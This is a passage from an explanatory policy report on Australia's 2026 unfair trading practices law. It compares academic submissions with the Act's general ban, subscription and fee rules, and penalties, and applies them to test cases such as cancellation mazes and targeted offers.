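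By 2023, Manwaring was focusing more on who would enforce the law and who would break it. Manwaring wanted an activist regulator that would work with regulators in other countries. Manwaring and Brady also argued that fines on companies were "not the whole story" when multinational platforms have so much money. In serious and repeated cases, they wanted civil penalties for directors, officers and others who were knowingly involved. In a separate answer, Manwaring suggested also considering remedies against individuals who had been reckless. That could matter a lot in practice, because an executive who approves a new sales system may deliberately avoid learning exactly how it works.

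The four-part package barely changed between the two submissions. The "blacklist" became a "denylist", and Manwaring stated explicitly that the list should not be exhaustive. The second submission also described the Digital Authority in detail and added the arguments about an activist regulator and personal liability. It left out the DETOUR Bill, data minimisation, the ombudsman and competitors' lawsuits. Manwaring was answering different questions from a different body, so these omissions don't indicate that Manwaring's views had changed.

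### Cheong's test of unfairness

When the Treasury asked how a law should define "unfair", Manwaring replied that a general prohibition with a regularly updated list would be best. This answer describes the form of the law but includes no test for courts to apply to conduct that is not on the list. Cheong, who answered the same question separately, proposed such a test.

Cheong recommended the two-part test in Article 5 of the European Union's Directive. The practice must fall short of "professional diligence", meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith in that trade. It must also materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or be likely to. A practice does so if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

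Cheong's main argument is that this test looks at the effect on consumers instead of the trader's moral wrongdoing. The test is also broad enough to cover someone trying to cancel a subscription, because deciding whether to use a contractual right counts as a decision.

The two-part test should allow a truthful "only two left" message, because it gives buyers accurate information. The cancellation maze is a harder case because its customers already know what they want, so a seller could argue that the extra screens do not impair an *informed* decision. The Directive deals with this problem more directly in its separate rules on aggressive practices, which require courts to consider "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract. A country that copied only the two-part test would lack those rules.

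Personalised manipulation poses a different problem because the Directive normally asks how a practice would affect the average consumer, or the average member of a group that it targets or that is particularly vulnerable to it. That test suits an advertisement aimed at children, but it works less well for an offer that reaches one person at a bad moment, when the "group" may have a single member. Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would help because it recognises that personal circumstances, and not just categories such as age, can make someone vulnerable.

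Lawyers have also criticised the first part of the test, professional diligence. The Law Council of Australia's *Unfair trading practices* (2024) reports that the council's competition and consumer committee found the standard "inherently subjective" and thought businesses would struggle to know what it required, even with a definition in the statute. Cheong considers it objective, because a court asks what a reasonable person would expect of the trader. Both views are partly right, because the trader's own opinion is irrelevant but two reasonable judges could still disagree about what counts as honest practice in online retail.

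Cheong's test is compatible with Manwaring's package. It supplies the general standard that Manwaring leaves open, and the package provides a way to add detail to that standard. Neither Cheong nor Manwaring endorsed the other's proposal in the submission.

### Whether a list cures the uncertainty

The denylist has to provide the guidance that a general ban lacks, but the entries Manwaring suggests do not do this very well. One would cover conduct that has "the effect or purpose of impairing a consumer's autonomy or decision-making capabilities". Another would cover attempts to exploit or create a particular vulnerability.

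The entry on autonomy closely resembles the main ban in the DETOUR Bill, but without the limits to user interfaces and to consent or data. It can therefore cover connected devices, but it is also about as broad as a general prohibition. A web designer would learn much more from an entry that barred sellers from making cancelling take more steps than subscribing.

Business groups raised a similar objection in late 2024, when the Treasury proposed its own general ban with a grey list. In its December submission, the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained that the grey list "opens more questions than it answers". One item covered leaving out important information and another covered overwhelming consumers with it, so a business could not tell how much to disclose. Consult Australia, an industry body for consulting firms, asked the Treasury to drop the grey list or confine it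 to particular sectors.

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry also feared that officials would come to treat every example on a grey list as banned. The Law Council of Australia's competition and consumer committee thought this had already happened, to a significant degree, with the list of unfair contract terms in section 25. This complaint is slightly different, because a list that works as an outright ban is at least predictable, but it can catch harmless conduct. The Chamber gave the example of a countdown timer for scarce goods, which can stop one shopper from holding up everybody else.

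Manwaring's package allows a reasonable reply to the first complaint, that the list is vague. Regulators could add narrow entries as they learned from companies' reports which practices cause harm. The Law Council of Australia itself thought that a well-constructed grey list would give useful guidance if it were regularly reviewed and updated. It suggested additions such as misleading countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, which are much closer to what a denylist needs than Manwaring's own entries.

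The stop-and-review power could also soften the effect of an uncertain rule. The Chamber objected to maximum penalties of at least A$50 million for breaches of the proposed ban, and wanted a first contravention to lead to a warning. A stop order could serve a similar purpose if the regulator used it before asking a court for penalties. But Manwaring did not propose that sequence, and a company that had to suspend a profitable and lawful feature might consider the order much harsher than a warning.

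The package also leaves some uncertainty. Because the regulator can update the list quickly, a business may find that something it has just built to comply with the old list no longer complies. Only the general prohibition applies to conduct that has not yet been listed.

The official estimates for the 2026 reforms give some idea of what this may cost. According to the Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Senate Economics Committee on Competition and Consumer Amendment*, the government expected the general ban to cost businesses A$93.8 million a year, and the specific rules on subscriptions and on fees added during a purchase to cost A$29.4 million together. The general ban applies to far more businesses and practices, so the difference does not show how much its vagueness costs. The figures also exclude any savings to consumers, which would have to be counted in judging whether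 the ban is worth it.

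## How the 2026 Act compares with Manwaring's proposals

The 2026 Act includes the general ban that Manwaring wanted but leaves out most of the mechanisms meant to keep the ban up to date. It also sets detailed rules for subscriptions and added fees.

### From consultation to Act

The Treasury asked in 2023 whether Australia needed a ban, and the Treasury (2024) then asked how to design one. From 15 November to 13 December 2024 it consulted on a general prohibition combined with specific ones, which was close to the option Manwaring had supported, and received 53 submissions. The government announced in November 2025 that it would legislate. On 9 February 2026 it released a draft, the Treasury's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), for two weeks of public comment.

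The government introduced the Bill on 1 April. On 14 May the Senate referred it to a committee, which supported the Bill. According to Financial Newswire's *Call to amend ASIC Act to cover unfair practices* (2026), the committee also asked for an update on how the government would consider extending the ban to financial services. Parliament passed the Bill on 2 July. Neither house amended it, according to the law firm Mallesons' guide, *New ACL obligations* (2026), so lawyers' comments on the Bill also apply to the Act.

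The overlap with Manwaring's proposals is not evidence that they influenced the Act. The ACCC had recommended a ban three years before Manwaring's first submission, and Manwaring's second was one of 79 that the Treasury received in 2023. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), an official digest, traces the Bill to ACCC reports and Treasury consultations and does not mention Manwaring. Both submissions predate the draft legislation, so they can't show what Manwaring thinks of the Act.

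### The new test

The general ban, in section 28B of the ACL, applies to conduct in connection with supplying, or offering to supply, goods or services to a consumer. A court must find that the conduct does, or is likely to, manipulate the consumer or "unreasonably distort the environment" in which the consumer makes a decision, and that it causes, or is likely to cause, detriment. DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026) explains that "in connection with" is intended to cover what a business does after the sale as well.

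The exposure draft referred to conduct that would "unreasonably manipulate" the consumer. The government removed "unreasonably" from the manipulation part of the test before introducing the Bill, but kept it for distortion. Hunter and Ta (2026) concluded in *‘Don’t be a jerk laws’ introduced into Parliament* that this expanded the ban.

The expansion may be smaller than it looks. In the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the government describes manipulation as "wrongful interference" that changes what consumers do, against their interests, and says that "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted" marketing is not supposed to count. Under the draft, a seller could have admitted to manipulating customers and argued that this was reasonable. Now the seller has to argue that the conduct wasn't manipulation, and can use much of the same evidence. Courts can consult the memorandum, but they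 have to apply the words of the Act.

Distortion occurs when a business pushes people into a transaction they would probably not have made, or obstructs them in carrying out a decision they have already made, such as to seek a refund. The second situation covers long, confusing cancellation processes more clearly than the two-part European test that Cheong recommended does.

Like Cheong's test, section 28B focuses on the effect on consumers, and the government did not intend manipulation to require dishonesty. But the section has no standard of professional diligence, and it refers to "the consumer", where the European test normally refers to an average consumer. This could make the section easier to apply to an offer that targets one person at a bad moment, though no court has yet decided how much an individual's particular weaknesses matter.

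The first part of the test also resembles Manwaring's suggested denylist entry on impairing consumers' autonomy, although that entry did not require detriment. This may make little difference in practice, because detriment can include wasted time, frustration or less choice, according to the Parliamentary Library.

### Subscriptions, fees and penalties

The subscription rules are much more concrete. Before customers sign up, the seller must tell them that the contract is a subscription, what they may have to pay, how it renews and how to end it. Every method of cancelling must be straightforward, easy to find and limited to the steps reasonably necessary to end the contract and protect the subscriber's interests. Customers must be able to cancel online if they signed up online or if the seller offers online sign-up for the same kind of product.

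The government can also make regulations that require reminders during a subscription, for example before a free trial ends. It had not made any by 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper.

A business that displays a price must now show any separate transaction charge close to that price. If a theatre charges A$5 per booking, customers should see the charge when they see the ticket price, not at the checkout. The draft exempted delivery costs, but the Act does not. Optional extras, card surcharges and taxes on the supplier are still exempt.

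For companies, the maximum penalty is the greatest of A$100 million, three times the benefit gained or, if a court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of adjusted turnover during the breach. The A$100 million figure was A$50 million until March 2026. Individuals face up to A$2.5 million.

The general ban protects individual consumers, not businesses. The subscription rules also protect small businesses that sign a standard form contract and have either fewer than 100 employees or turnover below A$10 million. It is less clear whether the rules on transaction charges protect them too. The Parliamentary Library thinks they don't, while Mallesons thinks they do if the product is of a household kind and the offer is not made only to companies. The wording of the exposure draft supports Mallesons' view, because it excluded only offers made exclusively to companies.

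Financial products are outside the general ban because ASIC enforces a separate statute for them. The ACCC's Catriona Lowe warned the Senate committee that unscrupulous providers can exploit such differences between laws. The government said in its statement on the Act's passage, the Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026), that it was working with ASIC and the states on financial services. It was also consulting until 10 July on protection for small businesses and franchisees.

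### The proposals one by one

| Manwaring's proposal | In the 2026 Act? | In other Australian law? |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | Yes, for individual consumers | No |
| List of specific practices | Partly: examples of possible unfairness, and firm rules on subscriptions and charges | Partly: the ACL already bans some practices, such as bait advertising |
| List that the regulator can update | No | No |
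| Stop-and-review power | No | Partly: a court can grant an injunction |
| Technology assessment panels | No | Partly: an ACCC inquiry did some similar work until 2025 |
| Compulsory disclosure to a regulator | No | Partly: the ACCC can demand information about a suspected breach |
| Personal liability | Yes | Yes, for people knowingly involved in a breach |
| Lawsuits by competitors | No separate rule | Yes, through the ACL's general remedies |

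Section 28B(6) gives examples of conduct that *may* be unfair, such as impeding customers' legal rights, leaving out important information or presenting it in an overwhelming way, and using a website's design to unreasonably pressure or obstruct customers. The ACCC would still have to prove both parts of the test in each case, so the examples are closer to the list of unfair contract terms in section 25 than to the European blacklist. They are also nearly as broad as the ban. The cancellation rule is much more specific, but it covers only one practice.

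The ACCC also cannot add to the list. The regulations that the Parliamentary Library describes can change what subscription sellers must tell customers and exempt more contracts or charges. The government says these powers help to "future proof" the law, but none of them would add a new manipulative practice to section 28B. Parliament can disallow the regulations, and the minister must arrange a review within two years of the start date. If a new tactic appears in 2028, the ACCC can warn businesses about it in guidance, but only a court can decide whether it breaches the ban.

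The ACCC would also need a court order to halt a practice while it investigates. Australian law already has a precedent for stopping something before examining it, since the ACL lets a minister temporarily ban goods that may injure people. But that power covers physical safety, so it would not apply to a countdown timer.

The lack of compulsory disclosure is the most serious omission if Manwaring is right about secrecy. The new rules make sellers disclose prices and contract terms to customers, but don't make them disclose their data practices or experiments to a regulator. Under section 155 of the Competition and Consumer Act, the ACCC can compel a company to provide information about a possible breach, but this helps only once the ACCC suspects one. The government has given the ACCC another A$67.7 million over four years for enforcement, which may help it look for breaches, but the money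 has to cover competition law as well as consumer law.

The Act mostly extends the existing rules on personal liability. The ACL already allowed penalties against people who were knowingly concerned in a company's breach, and in the Captain Cook College case the High Court upheld a finding against an executive on that basis. The same rule will apply to section 28B, and a court will be able to disqualify individuals from managing companies. This covers most of what Manwaring and Brady asked for, but not Manwaring's separate suggestion about people who were merely reckless.

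The Act did not need a new rule to let competitors take action, because anyone can already ask a court for an injunction against a breach of the ACL's general protections, and anyone who loses money because of a breach can sue for damages. Section 28B is one of those protections, so an honest gym could in principle take action against a rival that traps members, though it would be harder to prove that it lost customers as a result.

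### The test cases from July 2027

The cancellation maze is the easiest case because the subscription rules prohibit requiring more steps than are reasonably necessary to cancel, so no one has to prove manipulation. A seller could probably show one screen warning that the customer will lose stored photographs, since that protects the subscriber's interests, but not three screens of discount offers.

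The subscription rules apply to older contracts only once they are renewed, extended, continued or varied after the start date. But the general ban applies to any conduct from 1 July 2027, even if the customer signed up years earlier. A convoluted cancellation process that obstructs people who have decided to leave closely fits one of the examples in section 28B(6).

The shop with two pairs of shoes left should still be able to tell customers so. According to DLA Piper, under the explanatory memorandum a scarcity message can be a legitimate way to show remaining stock, but it can become unfair if the seller uses it to create false urgency, especially in combination with other tactics. Showing a true message once seems safe. If the shop repeated it every few seconds beside a timer unrelated to stock, the ACCC could argue that the page as a whole put customers under unreasonable pressure.

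The outcome for the offer timed to low blood sugar is much harder to predict. Unlike the DETOUR Bill, the new ban is not limited to user interfaces. The seller's use of its own research also counts against the seller, because the explanatory memorandum mentions exploiting common biases as a possible form of manipulation. It may not matter that software picked the moment and no employee knew about this wearer.

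The seller would reply that offering food to hungry people at a normal price is very ordinary marketing. It could also argue that the wearer suffered no detriment, and whether that is true may depend on the wearer.

The Act makes it easier for the ACCC to challenge a seller's silence, which is often difficult under section 18. Failing to disclose important information is now an example of possible unfairness in its own right. Even if the seller disclosed the practice in a privacy policy and the wearer read it, the timing could still be manipulative. If the ACCC finds out about the practice, it can make a reasonable argument that was not available before.

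### Criticism of the draft and the Bill

In a joint submission led by the Consumer Policy Research Centre (2026), consumer groups complained that the exposure draft was "not a ban on unfair trading", because it never simply said that businesses must not act unfairly. They also thought it focused too much on the moment of sale, relied too heavily on disclosure and gave too few examples. They called the subscription rules "convoluted and full of loopholes". In its summary, *Submission from consumer advocates on Treasury’s consultation on unfair trading practices* (2026), the Justice and Equity Centre, which joined the submission, objected to "too many exceptions and qualifications".

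The government addressed some of these complaints in the Bill. Besides removing "unreasonably", it expanded the examples and dropped the exemptions from the subscription rules for utilities and prescription healthcare products. It did not add a free-standing ban on unfairness. The Bill defines "unfair trading practices" by the two-part test, so conduct that seems unfair for some other reason is still not covered.

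By May the consumer groups wanted the Senate to pass the Bill as soon as possible. In the Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Make unfair illegal* (2026), 20 organisations asked Parliament to add an equivalent ban for financial services and to list "lead generation" as an example of unfair conduct. Lead generation means collecting people's contact details to use or sell for sales pitches, and the groups' definition included businesses that hide why they are collecting personal data. Adding this example would have brought the list closer to Manwaring's concern with data. Parliament made neither change, though the groups thought the general ban would already cover much harmful lead generation.

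The groups also argued that the ban would be worth its cost. They cited a European Commission estimate that unfair online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, against compliance costs of no more than €737 million. Scaling by GDP, they put the Australian figures at over A$1 billion in harm and A$110 million in compliance costs. But the EU has banned unfair practices since 2005, so the €7.9 billion is harm that continues despite a ban and doesn't measure how much harm a ban would prevent.

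Business groups had the opposite worry about the draft. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, wanted to limit detriment to material financial loss because it feared that courts would later rule against common practices, such as urgency messages, because they waste people's time. That limit would have protected sellers from trivial claims but excluded many obstructive cancellation processes, which annoy many customers but cause each of them little financial loss.

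The Law Council of Australia objected twice to the short time allowed for comment. In February, its submission on the exposure draft contrasted the short consultation with the 30 to 60 days recommended by the government's Office of Impact Analysis. In May, its competition and consumer committee complained that the Senate had allowed fewer than ten business days, according to the Law Council's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026). A ban had been under discussion since 2023, but people had much less time to comment on its wording. The committee also pointed out what it considered a wrong cross-reference in section 28B(3), but Parliament passed the Bill unamended.

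The committee mainly objected that the Bill was too uncertain. It wanted the ban to cover only conduct that "significantly", "materially" or "substantially" manipulates consumers, with an exception for conduct that protects a supplier's legitimate interests, like the one in the rules on unfair contract terms. It also thought the explanatory memorandum did not explain "wrongful interference" or "generally accepted" marketing well enough.

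This is a fair criticism of a law with such large penalties, and it is close to Manwaring's own complaint about broad standards. The government's answer is a 12-month wait before the law starts and extra money for ACCC guidance. That should help more with common designs than with new ones. The phrase "generally accepted" could also be a problem for consumers, because a manipulative design might seem acceptable if every large website uses it.

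Kimberlee Weatherall and Jacky Zeng of the University of Sydney discussed the draft in *Unfair trading practices* (2026). They noted that the government, in its National AI Plan, treats existing laws, including the ACL, as sufficient to protect Australians' rights and safety. The final Act only partly supports that position. Section 28B could apply if a shop's chatbot pressures a customer into buying an upgrade, but it would not help somebody whom software had unfairly rejected for a job, because no one was supplying that person with goods or services as a consumer. The changes between the draft and the Bill broadened the ban but did not remove that limit.
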